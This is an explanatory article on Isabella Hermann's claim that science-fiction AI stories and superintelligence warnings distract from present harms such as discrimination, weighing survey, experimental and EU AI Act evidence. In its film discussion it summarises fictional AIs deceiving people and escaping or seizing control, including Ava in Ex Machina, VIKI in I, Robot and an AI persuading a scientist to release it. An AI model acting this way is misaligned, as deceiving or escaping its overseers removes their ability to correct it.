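# Isabella Hermann's argument that superintelligence narratives distract from present-day AI governance

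## Who is Isabella Hermann, and how has her view of AI developed?

Isabella Hermann is a German political scientist who works on science fiction. Since 2018 she has argued that films about conscious machines and robot uprisings give people a false picture of artificial intelligence. She thinks this picture distracts from harm that real AI systems already do, such as discrimination, and from the regulation that could deal with it. She makes this distraction claim about fiction with little hedging, but she is more careful about warnings from scientists and company heads that AI could wipe out humanity. In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024), she left open whether such warnings distract from real problems.

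Superintelligence, the idea behind many of those warnings, means a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, so a catastrophe that leaves survivors can still count. Reinhard Heil, introducing an interview with the novelist Karl von Wendt, describes the AI version as a system that escapes control and either endangers humanity's existence or severely and lastingly limits its potential to develop. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, manipulation, and exploitative work for the people who prepare the data. Researchers can document these harms case by case, but human extinction has no past cases, so estimates of that risk have to rely on argument and forecast.

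Hermann came to AI from international relations. She studied political science in Munich and worked on a doctorate in International Relations in Frankfurt from 2009 to 2014, according to her profile in Speakerinnen, a directory of women speakers. After jobs at a political foundation and an advisory firm, she worked from 2018 to 2021 at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities, where she coordinated a working group on AI and human responsibility. The post put her close to German policy debate. In 2020, for example, she moderated a discussion on AI with two state secretaries for the federal government's press office.

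Her work since then has moved toward fiction and the future in general. She directed the Present Futures Forum at the Technical University of Berlin in 2021, and from 2023 to 2025 she and the novelist Aiki Mira hosted "Das war morgen" ("That was tomorrow"), a science fiction podcast from the public broadcaster SWR. She has written two books for general readers, *Science-Fiction zur Einführung* (an introduction to the genre, 2023) and *Zukunft ohne Angst* ("Future Without Fear", 2025). The Weizenbaum Institute's profile lists her as an associate researcher in Berlin from March 2026 to September 2027. Her project there is about how "desirable digital futures" from science fiction literature could help a real, democratic digital transformation.

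### The 2018 essay

Much of Hermann's later argument already appears in *Terminator won't save us*, a short essay published in December 2018 by HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society. The essay opens with Aya Jaff, an entrepreneur and coder who works on machine learning, in which programs pick up patterns from data. Jaff writes programs that optimise very specific tasks, but when she describes her job, people imagine her building Hollywood robots that might take over the world. Hermann thinks the media echo this fear when they illustrate articles on AI with the Terminator, Ava from *Ex Machina* or the Cylons, the humanlike machines of *Battlestar Galactica*. By then, some German researchers had started the hashtag #notmyrobots, where anyone could post such misleading pictures.

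She accepts that the genre is connected to technology. She writes that digitalisation, big data and machine learning set off a wave of films about surveillance and robots, and that these films can be read as a sort of technology impact assessment, though that reading misses the purpose the machines serve in them.

In Hermann's view, science fiction uses AI to tell stories about people. Part of the appeal is pleasure in disaster, a point she takes from Susan Sontag's 1965 essay on science fiction films. Another part is people's longing to create a being like themselves and their dread that it will dominate them, a motif that predates computers and appears in *Frankenstein* and the Golem legend. The humanoid robot can also stand in for people whom society treats as outsiders. So she reads *Terminator* as being about the desire for a saviour, *Ex Machina* about emancipation in a feminist sense,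 and *Battlestar Galactica* about not knowing friend from foe. A machine with modest abilities would not suit any of these plots, so the AI has to become "almighty, magical or mystical".

Real AI, she says, is a technical tool that is already used in translation, logistics, recruitment and cancer detection, and it could make life better. She warns, however, of discrimination through data. Machines learn from records of what people have done, which carry past inequalities. Her example is predictive policing in the United States, where crime-forecasting software directs police attention to people who belong to a group with a supposedly criminal history, mostly African Americans. A past injustice then becomes a prediction about the future. This requires only biased records and an authority that trusts the output, not a machine with intentions of its own.

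Hermann argues that the people who write the code should be more diverse and should understand the social context of their data, and that the public should be informed and attentive. Above all, she wants "bold policy and smart regulation" that defends democratic values, including the protection of minorities. She calls the German government's AI strategy a promising start, though she thinks Germany could spend much more on it. All this matters to her, she concludes, because people who think of AI as an uncontrollable force forget that human beings make it and can therefore make it differently.

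This is a persuasive account of what film robots mean, but it is thin evidence that they distract from present-day AI governance. Jaff's anecdote and the press pictures suggest that many people have the wrong image of AI. They do not show that these people care less about biased policing, or that legislators with the same image would pass weaker laws, and Hermann offers no data for either claim. Her examples of AI are also narrow programs, each with one task, as one would expect from an essay written almost four years before ChatGPT. She responds to the popular fear of a machine takeover, and does not discuss superintelligence or the arguments of researchers who worry about it.

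### Her later texts

In order of date, with the talks and books that bear on the subject:

- November 2020: *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, a letter to *Nature Machine Intelligence* about fiction as one of the "AI narratives" that shape research, public acceptance and political decisions.
- 2021, in print 2023: Hermann's paper in *AI & Society*, on AI in science fiction as human drama for a human audience.
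- 2021: *Die Doppelblind-Mission*, with the novelist Tom Turtschi, a story about AI and war with her analysis around it; science fiction, she writes there, is not foresight.
- 2021: a short essay on what she calls the anti-dystopia, in the journal forum *Fantastikforschung als Hoffnungsforschung* by Wiedergrün, Unterhuber and colleagues.
- 2023: *Science-Fiction zur Einführung*, with a long chapter on robots and AI.
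- June 2024: the essay on AI in universities, with its remark on extinction warnings.
- October 2024: *Von der Utopie zur Realität*, a talk in Upper Austria in praise of solarpunk, an optimistic strand of science fiction about sustainable communities.
- 2025: *Zukunft ohne Angst*, her book on the anti-dystopia.

### From misleading stories to better ones

The subject of the works in this list gradually shifts from AI to the future in general. The change is less abrupt than it looks, because Hermann had already called for "a positive narrative for the future" in her 2018 essay. She said very little there about what such a narrative would be like, and her two books are partly an attempt to fill that gap.

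The first of these books treats science fiction as an instrument. In a review, *Zwischen Metapher und Möglichkeit*, Penke (2024) reports that Hermann compares the genre to a magnifying glass and sees it as a way to think about how people might live, not a source of quick solutions. A story can explore what is technically and socially possible, or it can serve as a metaphor for the present. *Blade Runner* is a metaphor in this sense, more about the years in which it was made than about any future. Penke, a literary scholar at the University of Siegen, likes the book and thinks it helps readers tell insight from nonsense, but he is not convinced by how it classifies science fiction. Hermann places works on a continuum from technical exploration to parable, yet describes the two ends as if a work had to be one or the other, which looks to him more like a polarity. He would rather distinguish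 technical from social perspectives and ask who gains and who loses when a technology arrives.

That objection is relevant to her argument about AI. If a film can be both a speculation about technology and a metaphor, showing that the Terminator is a metaphor does not settle whether the speculation has any value.

The second book begins with dystopias, stories about bad societies that take present fears to an extreme. By Hermann's count, mentions of "Dystopie" in German newspapers rose from four to more than 500 within 25 years, and mentions of the adjective "dystopisch" rose from one in 1998 to over 700 in 2023. These counts are weak evidence that people have lost hope, since they measure only how often the words appear, and Hermann herself points out that journalists now use them for heatwaves and opinion polls as well as novels.

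Hermann has become more cautious about how dystopias affect their audience. In her 2021 essay in Wiedergrün and colleagues' forum, she wrote that teaching people through catastrophe tends to paralyse them more than it helps. By 2025 she says only that it "can" paralyse, and she also cites evidence on the other side. One study found that reading stories such as *The Hunger Games* could make young people more open to radical political action for justice. A British survey found that people who had just seen the climate disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* were more worried about climate change, at least for a while, and more willing to act. A frightening and implausible film can therefore direct attention to a real problem, so exaggeration alone does not make a story a distraction. This does not refute her argument about AI, because *The Day After Tomorrow* drew attention to the problem it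 depicts, whereas her complaint about *Terminator* is that it directs attention to the wrong thing.

Hermann does not call for more utopias either. She is suspicious of these pictures of an ideal society because she thinks a ruling elite tends to impose them, they can become totalitarian, and they exclude everyone who cannot or will not belong. She has some sympathy for what the literary scholar Tom Moylan calls the critical utopia, which admits flaws and keeps changing. But she objects that such stories begin when the good society already exists, and nobody explains how to get there from a bad starting point.

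In the book, Hermann introduces the anti-dystopia as a type of story that opposes dystopian forms of society without dreaming of an unreachable utopia. Futures Garden's *Anti-Dystopia*, a set of unsigned reader's notes with page references, gives her fuller definition. The story begins in present-day, man-made catastrophes such as climate change or social inequality. Disaster does not have to lead to an oppressive, dystopian society, because the characters hold on to justice, community and a readiness to change. The story also stays imperfect, with people who keep striving, contradict themselves and never arrive at a final state. In *Das Konzept der Anti-Dystopie als Narrativ für die Zukunft*, the abstract of a talk, she describes the future as chaotic and full of contradictions, but not necessarily bad.

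Her model is Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future* (2020), in which institutions and individuals struggle with the climate crisis and solve only part of it. Robinson had called the book anti-dystopian. His earlier novel *New York 2140* also illustrates the idea, as people still find ways to live better in a city flooded by the sea.

AI has a small part in all this. The 2021 essay lists it, along with digitalisation, at the end of a long series of self-made threats that runs from extreme weather to surveillance. It also includes both blind faith in technical fixes and unfounded scepticism about technology among the contradictions people have to live with. The 2025 book has a section on technological liberation. Her comments on endings are more closely linked to her old argument. She complains that Hollywood dystopias often end with an easy rescue by a hero or a new invention,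 before anyone has to work out how to go on. In 2018 she had described *Terminator* as a film about the wish for a saviour. She prefers stories in which no saviour comes and people have to organise.

Sönnichsen (2026), in *Hermann, Isabella. Zukunft ohne Angst*, a review for the journal *Zeitschrift für Fantastikforschung*, praises Hermann's book as well argued and accessible, and values anti-dystopias as implicit theories of social change that leave room for conflict. But he cannot tell whether the anti-dystopia is a genre, a type of narrative or a way of rereading books that critics already know, and he wants it distinguished more clearly from related forms such as solarpunk. He also finds that Hermann only briefly discusses how stories might affect parliaments, public participation or political institutions. This is a real gap for a political scientist who once put bold regulation at the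 top of her list, and Sönnichsen suggests filling it with more democratic theory.

### Where the record ends

The June 2024 essay is Hermann's latest recorded statement on AI risk. Her public appearances since then have been on other subjects. The programme for *Future Without Fear*, her Silbersalz Festival lecture of 2 November 2025, mentions climate disasters, surveillance states and democracies under pressure, but not AI, superintelligence or regulation. Two podcast interviews are undated. The description of Sean Pillot de Chenecey's interview with her for *The New Abnormal* lists AI and robotics among her topics but does not report her position, and SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, advertises a conversation about science fiction ideas that became real. Her Weizenbaum Institute profile mentions digital transformation but not AI. These sources do not show whether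 the rapid progress of AI since 2024 has changed her mind.

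## Why does she think science fiction misleads people about AI?

The fullest version of the argument comes from Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, a paper that the journal *AI & Society* published online that year and in print in 2023. She calls the machines of the genre "science-fictional AI", a term that covers robots as well as all-powerful computer systems. Her argument about them has four steps:

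1. Drama needs machines with human feelings or enormous power, so films invent them, whatever real technology can do.
2. Some viewers, journalists and scholars read these machines literally, as forecasts or descriptions of real AI.
3. A literal reading makes the machine look like an independent actor and hides the people and institutions behind it.
4. Attention then goes to the wrong risks, such as a machine with a will of its own, and away from what companies and governments already do to people with AI.

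Hermann's argument depends on the premise that stories about AI influence research, public acceptance and regulation. If they do, she writes, then taking them too literally can mislead. She draws this premise from other scholars, mainly Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study AI narratives, and does not test it herself.

### From drama to blindness

The first step in her argument goes back to her 2018 essay, where she noted that a machine with modest abilities would not suit the plots of most AI films. In these films, as Hermann describes them, either a machine with a body tries to become human, like the android Data in *Star Trek*, or a computer system wants to rule humanity, like Skynet in *Terminator*. Actors usually play or voice the machines with bodies. The director Willi Kubica told a 2019 panel in Berlin that a learning AI is perfect for a story because a film character should always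 learn something on its journey.

A metaphorical reading treats a fictional machine as standing for something human or social. Read literally, HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a warning about computers that turn on their crew. Hermann prefers to read HAL as a metaphor for organisations that cannot admit their flaws and blame "human error" instead.

Cave and Dihal have argued that stories about intelligent machines should broadly reflect what the technology can do. Hermann agrees about science communication but not about fiction. She argues that demanding accuracy would deprive artists of their freedom and the genre of its metaphors, and would give novelists and directors a responsibility that belongs to politicians, scientists and science communicators. She wants people to read films differently and doesn't ask filmmakers to change them.

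Her third step relies on "sociotechnical blindness", a concept she takes from a 2017 paper by Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio. In their view, an AI system includes the software, the researchers, the people who set up the institutions in which the software runs, and the people who monitor and maintain it. Sociotechnical blindness means overlooking all these people. It allows someone to believe that AI systems became what they are without human intervention, and that belief encourages misleading ideas about the future.

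Elsewhere, Hermann's paper describes an internal Amazon recruiting tool that learned from past data that men were the best candidates for technical jobs. Someone who sees the whole system, and not only the software, will ask why the company's records favoured men, who decided to train a program on them, and who checked the results, instead of concluding that the machine was prejudiced.

The concept helps identify who is answerable, but it helps less in judging how well those people can predict or control what they have built, since a system made by many people can still surprise all of them.

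### Ex Machina and two other films

In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2015), Nathan, the owner of a dominant internet company, has secretly built a humanlike robot, Ava, in a remote laboratory. He brings in Caleb, a shy employee, to test how human she is. Caleb falls in love with Ava, who fools both men and escapes.

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics who advised Garland, thought the film was great because people could spend the rest of the evening arguing about whether Ava is conscious. Hermann finds such discussions philosophically interesting, but she does not think they help anyone see where AI's risks are. She says the film also gives a wrong impression of how science works. Ava's shimmering blue brain is close to pure magic, and it is not believable that one man built her alone in the wilderness.

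Hermann herself reads the film as a story about men and women. Nathan is a mad scientist in the line of Frankenstein and a portrait of male ego in the technology industry. Ava is a woman a man made for his pleasure, like the statue in the Pygmalion myth. Hermann had already written in her 2020 letter *Beware of fictional AI narratives* that the film shows intelligent women, not robots, as the perceived threat. One critic complained that Ava gets what she wants only by playing the femme fatale, while another admired the film for showing a patriarchal system that measures her worth by how men respond to her. Hermann does not take a side, because on either view the film is about present-day sexism, not the pressing problems of AI.

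She would like viewers to see the risk that software they do not notice will manipulate them to serve other people's political and commercial interests.

But the film already contains that risk. Nathan trained Ava on his company's data about human interaction. Hermann calls this part quite plausible, and she accepts that a system trained this way might manipulate people. A viewer who took that part literally would come away with a concern close to hers. So which parts of a film people read literally seems to matter more than whether they read it literally. Hermann also has no evidence about what audiences took from *Ex Machina*.

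Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001) follows David, a robot boy who needs his human mother's love. One scholar reads the film as easing the way for robot rights. Hermann thinks the debate over robot rights mainly distracts from human rights and welfare. She points to the robot Sophia, which Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017 and which seems to have more "rights" there than Saudi women. Treating machines as people also draws attention away from the workers behind them, who live mostly in the Global South. Some do small online tasks that supply AI systems with data. Others moderate content for social platforms and suffer psychological damage from the violent material they have to watch.

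Critics who read a film metaphorically can still disagree about what it is about. Hermann reads *A.I.* as a film about human cruelty, in which people torturing discarded robots in an arena represents what humans do to each other. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, also rejects literal readings, but sees the film as showing a corporation that keeps telling a fairy tale about turning fiction into science while the sea rises.

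Hermann reads *I, Robot* (2004) in a similar way. Its household robots work as slaves, which she takes to represent oppression in a profit-driven economy. Its central computer, VIKI, seizes control because humans keep waging war and poisoning the Earth. Hermann sees this as a criticism of moral reasoning that sacrifices individuals for the greater good. She warns engineers against using Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which are supposed to stop his fictional robots from harming people. Asimov invented the laws as a plot device, and their failures make good stories.

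Hermann was more relaxed about literal readings in her article on AI and war from the same year. In it, Hermann and Turtschi present his short story in three parts, and she places each on her continuum from real technology to metaphor. A soldier steers an armed drone through a foggy valley, killing monsters and collecting points. Her commander then tells her that nobody, himself included, may know whether a mission is real or a simulation. In the last part, a girl in the valley sees one of the drone's mechanical spiders kill her father. The monsters were people, and the sensors had falsified what the soldier saw. Hermann places the opening, with its drones and swarms, close to weapons that exist or are conceivable. She places the ending near the metaphorical pole because it deals with propaganda and a war over resources, which technology worsens but does not create.

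She even allows that a viewer can take *The Matrix* as a real warning against building intelligent machines or as an image of totalitarianism. She also mentions fully autonomous weapons among current developments. This is in some tension with the *AI & Society* paper, where she sets aside conflict between humans and machines as fiction and leaves weapons out of her list of harms.

### Two films that claim to inform

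Hermann is stricter with films billed as science communication, since they are supposed to be factual. *Ghost in the Machine* (2019), a short documentary by two institutes in Cambridge, is about whether machines could become conscious. It combines researcher interviews with a fictional story in which an AI, played by a child, tries to talk a scientist into letting it out. Hermann suspects that *Ex Machina* was the model. She asks what a science film gains from casting a real child, when this obscures the fact that people make AI systems.

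The other film is *The Intelligence Explosion* (2017), a drama from a Guardian series on science. A company representative, a programmer and an ethicist discuss whether they can give a robot called Günther safeguards against turning evil. While they talk, Günther becomes superintelligent and leaves for a higher form of existence. Hermann addresses superintelligence directly only in her few lines on this film. She objects that the film presents AI as uncontrollable and encourages talk of "AI supremacy" and the Singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence permanently surpasses human intelligence. She does not discuss whether superintelligence is possible or whether anyone could control it. She cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil on the subject, but no researcher who has argued that such a system would be dangerous.

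Her complaint about casting is fair, since viewers learn nothing about how AI works from an actor with a few robotic features. The charge of sociotechnical blindness fits *The Intelligence Explosion* less well, because its plot is mostly three people arguing about what they should build into a machine.

### The harms she names and the remedies she wants

In the abstract, Hermann lists the real risks as "scoring, nudging, discrimination, exploitation, and surveillance" of people by governments and corporations. Nudging means steering people's choices without forcing them. Her examples of discrimination include bias against women, institutional racism and the degradation of poor and marginalised people. She also worries about machines that manipulate people for someone else's benefit by convincingly simulating emotions, and about assistants such as Alexa and Siri, whose female personas cater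 to what developers and users expect.

The last two concerns are still relevant. *Exploring technologies through imaginary worlds* (Mehnert, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a journal issue on science fiction and technology assessment, the study of how new technologies affect society. It gives an example from May 2024, when OpenAI was presenting a new version of ChatGPT and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man who loves his operating system. The example complicates Hermann's second step, because here a company invited the literal reading. The introduction also repeats her warning that such readings obscure urgent problems, and adds copyright infringement as one of those problems.

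Hermann is much less specific about remedies than about harms. She asks for human intervention "in the form of ethics, norms, standards, and regulation". She also asks scholars who work with science fiction to remember that it consists of stories and metaphors, and science communicators to avoid its clichés. She does not name a law, an authority or a duty that she would impose on a company, or say which measures the robot films are supposed to have delayed.

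### Do the premises hold up?

Hermann supports her claim that popular AIs are human-like or superhuman with a representative German survey from 2019, in which the German Informatics Society asked for the best-known and most influential AIs in science fiction. The Allensbach Institute, a polling organisation, questioned 1,283 people aged 16 and over. The Terminator, R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, the talking car K.I.T.T., Data, Agent Smith from *The Matrix* and Sonny from *I, Robot* led both categories. The Terminator scored 76 per cent, R2-D2 65 and K.I.T.T. 59, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the company Yokogawa.

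Yokogawa takes these figures to mean that the characters represent AI in people's minds. If Hermann describes the question correctly, the figures show only that the characters are famous. People can know the Terminator well without expecting such a machine to exist. Four of the six characters are on the humans' side, so the list supports Hermann's point about human-like machines better than it supports any claim that fiction teaches people to fear AI.

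A larger sample of fiction gives a similar result. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) chose 115 fictional AIs for *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, with help from seven experts from the Japanese science fiction writers' association. Two experts scored traits such as consciousness, friendliness and human shape on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers then grouped the AIs statistically.

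| Group | Number of AIs | Consciousness | Human shape | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (e.g. Astro Boy) | 46 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Buddy (e.g. HAL 9000) | 26 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Infrastructure (e.g. Skynet) | 25 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Machine (simple automata) | 18 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

Only 40 per cent of the AIs belong to the human group, but three of the four groups, with 97 of the 115 AIs, have average consciousness scores above 0.8. This is good support for Hermann's first step, because it shows that fictional AI nearly always has a mind, even when it doesn't look human. The friendliness scores are again higher than one would expect if the genre were mostly about killer robots.

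However, the sample doesn't represent what audiences see. The experts picked works for variety and kept only the original when AIs were similar, which underrepresents the most common types. Of the 115 AIs, 93 first appeared in novels and only seven in films, and nearly all come from Japan or the United States. Osawa and colleagues share Hermann's worry about stereotypes, but they describe their analysis as correlative, not causal.

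*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) provides the closest support for the later steps. It draws on interviews with 25 academics in the summer of 2020 about which stories dominate talk of AI, who tells them and which are missing. The Terminator was the most common science fiction example. Several interviewees noticed that such stories tend to leave out designers and operators, an omission also called sociotechnical blindness. The interviewees disagreed about how likely superintelligence is but agreed that the topic drew attention away from the opportunities of AI and from critical and diverse voices. One said that the vivid stories in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, two prominent writers on superintelligence, make the subject easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk.

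These interviews show that some academics shared Hermann's view, not that it is correct. Chubb and colleagues say they studied what experts believe about the dominant stories, not the stories themselves, and their questions assumed that some stories dominate. Part of the testimony is also outdated. Almost all the interviewees thought that superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one dismissed the idea that AI could substitute for humans as "absolute nonsense" because systems could do only narrow tasks. That description no longer fits general-purpose AI.

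Other scholars accept the gap she describes but use science fiction to help understand AI. Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023), in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?*, contrast the killer robot of popular stories with the realistic near-term effects of AI. They interviewed technologists, science fiction writers and other experts, held a workshop, and led an analysis of almost 100 recent works of science fiction to find themes that matter for policy. The 2024 article *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* similarly treats the genre's ideas as flexible tools for understanding new trends in AI, although it warns that apocalyptic stories may undermine public confidence in useful applications.

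The disagreement with Hermann is smaller than it looks, because she writes about blockbusters and lists books in her footnotes that do not fit her pattern, such as Ted Chiang's novella about digital pets. She also accepts, following the critic Darko Suvin, that foresight can be a legitimate secondary function of science fiction. Osawa and colleagues suggest matching the story to the system, which is a workable middle course. They recommend Satoshi Hase's novel *Beatless* for discussing who is responsible when AI runs a society's infrastructure, and advise against using humanlike robots for that purpose. This seems more useful for policy than a general warning about literal reading, because it specifies which fiction to use and for what.

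None of these studies shows that fiction changes what people believe about AI. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a survey for the German digital industry association Bitkom, found that 20 per cent of 1,004 respondents expected machines to take over the world someday, while about a quarter expected AI to fall short of its promise. Such a survey cannot show where people got either idea. To find out, researchers would have to ask people who had seen a film, and similar people who had not, about surveillance or discrimination as well as robots.

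The evidence that science fiction affects policy is even weaker. Mehnert and colleagues, including Hermann, assert that science fiction narratives guide regulatory priorities and influence the design of liability rules. Their example is data privacy law, where they say the story of an all-knowing algorithm facing an empowered citizen has shaped legislation. They do not trace this story about technology to any work of science fiction. Their evidence of influence on engineers is stronger, since Martin Cooper, the inventor of the mobile phone, said the communicator in *Star Trek* gave him an objective.

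Hermann quotes only one parliamentary document at length, a 2018 report on AI by a committee of the British House of Lords. The committee thought an ordinary person could be forgiven for picturing AI as a humanoid robot, but it described the AI of popular culture as "light-years away" from the more mundane reality.

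## Does talk of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

The House of Lords took up AI again after chatbots arrived. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation. Their committee still would not rule out a catastrophe.

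People use the distraction claim to mean at least three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

1. People who hear about catastrophe worry less about present harms. An experiment can test this by showing catastrophe stories to some people and not to others.
2. Lawmakers who are busy with catastrophe pass weaker or later laws against present harms. A delayed law does not prove this, because something else may have delayed it.
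3. Work on catastrophe takes money and experts away from work on present harms. Budgets and careers could show this, given some reason to think that the same money or person would otherwise have gone to present harms.

Hermann does not separate these claims. Almost all the evidence is about warnings in the news and in politics, not films, so it is more relevant to the question she left open in 2024 than to her firm claim about fiction. The evidence counts against the claim about public concern and gives little support to the claim about law. The claim about money and expertise is unresolved.

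### Public concern

The best test comes from two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025). Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describes three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had another 4,800 Americans in June.

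One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be.

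The catastrophe headlines increased belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate risks. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
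|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI can cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people, these changes should be negative, but six of the seven are positive. The exception is Study 2, where readers of the catastrophe headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, a result that narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Study 3 did not reproduce this drop. The unadjusted p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way in Study 3, which rules out a drop as large as 0.42.

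This is good evidence that a frightening article does not make its readers stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about attention, because participants can rate both dangers highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited sitting days. The participants also read only five headlines, which is very little compared with months of news coverage or growing up with *Terminator* films. A review of how people treat AI as human, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

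Evidence about the media is thinner. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines to show that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. *WHO and artificial intelligence* distinguishes "strong" narratives, about superintelligence or AI as an overwhelming force, from "weak" ones, about specific applications. It finds that public debate mostly repeats the strong kind, whereas policy documents contain both. But catastrophe can take up a large share of AI coverage without reducing the number of stories on other topics, if total coverage grows. The test of distraction is whether stories about discrimination became less common as stories about extinction increased.

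The closest available answer comes from a 2023 blog post by Erich Grunewald, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) uses as evidence. In Grunewald's Google search data, interest in AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady while existential risk was in the news. However, the data end in 2023 and measure public curiosity rather than media coverage.

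### Laws on present harms and laws on advanced AI

The European Union looks at first like a clear case of distraction. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, has strict rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, those that can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. These rules should have applied from 2 August 2026, the same day the Commission was due to receive powers over the most advanced general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

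In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the high-risk rules by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses affected. The European Commission's enforcement powers over advanced models still took effect on time. As the Commission sets out in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can now demand access to a model, order the provider to reduce its risks, fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, and have the model withdrawn from the market.

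The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the full order:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties and of the bans; transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
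| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The oldest rules in the table are about present harms, though someone rejected by a hiring program might conclude from the delay to the high-risk rules that Brussels cared more about advanced models. The bans of February 2025 cover scoring, manipulation and some kinds of surveillance, all of which are on Hermann's list. They also cover software that predicts whether an individual will commit a crime, which is close to the predictive policing she criticised in 2018. The law that postponed the high-risk rules also added the ban on sexual deepfakes.

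The delay has a fairly mundane explanation, which accounts for much of the gap between the two dates without any reference to catastrophe. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules, and that companies lacked technical standards explaining how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested those standards in May 2023, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026. For general-purpose models, the Commission relied on a code of practice instead, so it could start enforcement without waiting for standards.

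Politics and money explain more of the delay to the high-risk rules. Niestadt quotes the Draghi report on European competitiveness, which warned that too much regulation holds EU companies back, and gives the Commission's estimate that the delay would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Business groups asked for the delay, and telecoms associations wanted a longer one, until a year after the standards were ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also notes the official language of "simplification" and "burden reduction". Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains that the amendment only postponed the requirements.

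The civil liberties group Liberties attributes the delay to pressure from large technology companies and from governments, including those of the United States, Denmark and Germany. *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's wider package of digital proposals with industry position papers and finds many similarities. It also reports that the digital industry's yearly lobbying spending rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million.

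Similar wording does not prove influence, however. The lobby group CCIA Europe asked for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 and got them, but the Commission's proposal had already named both as the latest possible dates.

It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to lobbying and how much to missing standards, but nobody whose position Niestadt records wanted to postpone the hiring rules because extinction mattered more. Trade unions and civil society groups wrote an open letter against reopening the Act, and the European consumer organisation BEUC criticised the delay itself, but they did not prevail.

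In their review *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that catastrophe narratives are already changing policy. In September 2023, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of catastrophic AI risk, became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In California, the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 extinction statement, helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests of advanced models and made their developers liable.

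These examples show that people who worry about catastrophe have influenced proposals on advanced AI, but not that a law on present harms suffered as a result. The case of SB 1047 suggests the opposite. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because he thought it didn't address the dangers of smaller, specialised models. He signed several bills on deepfakes the same year.

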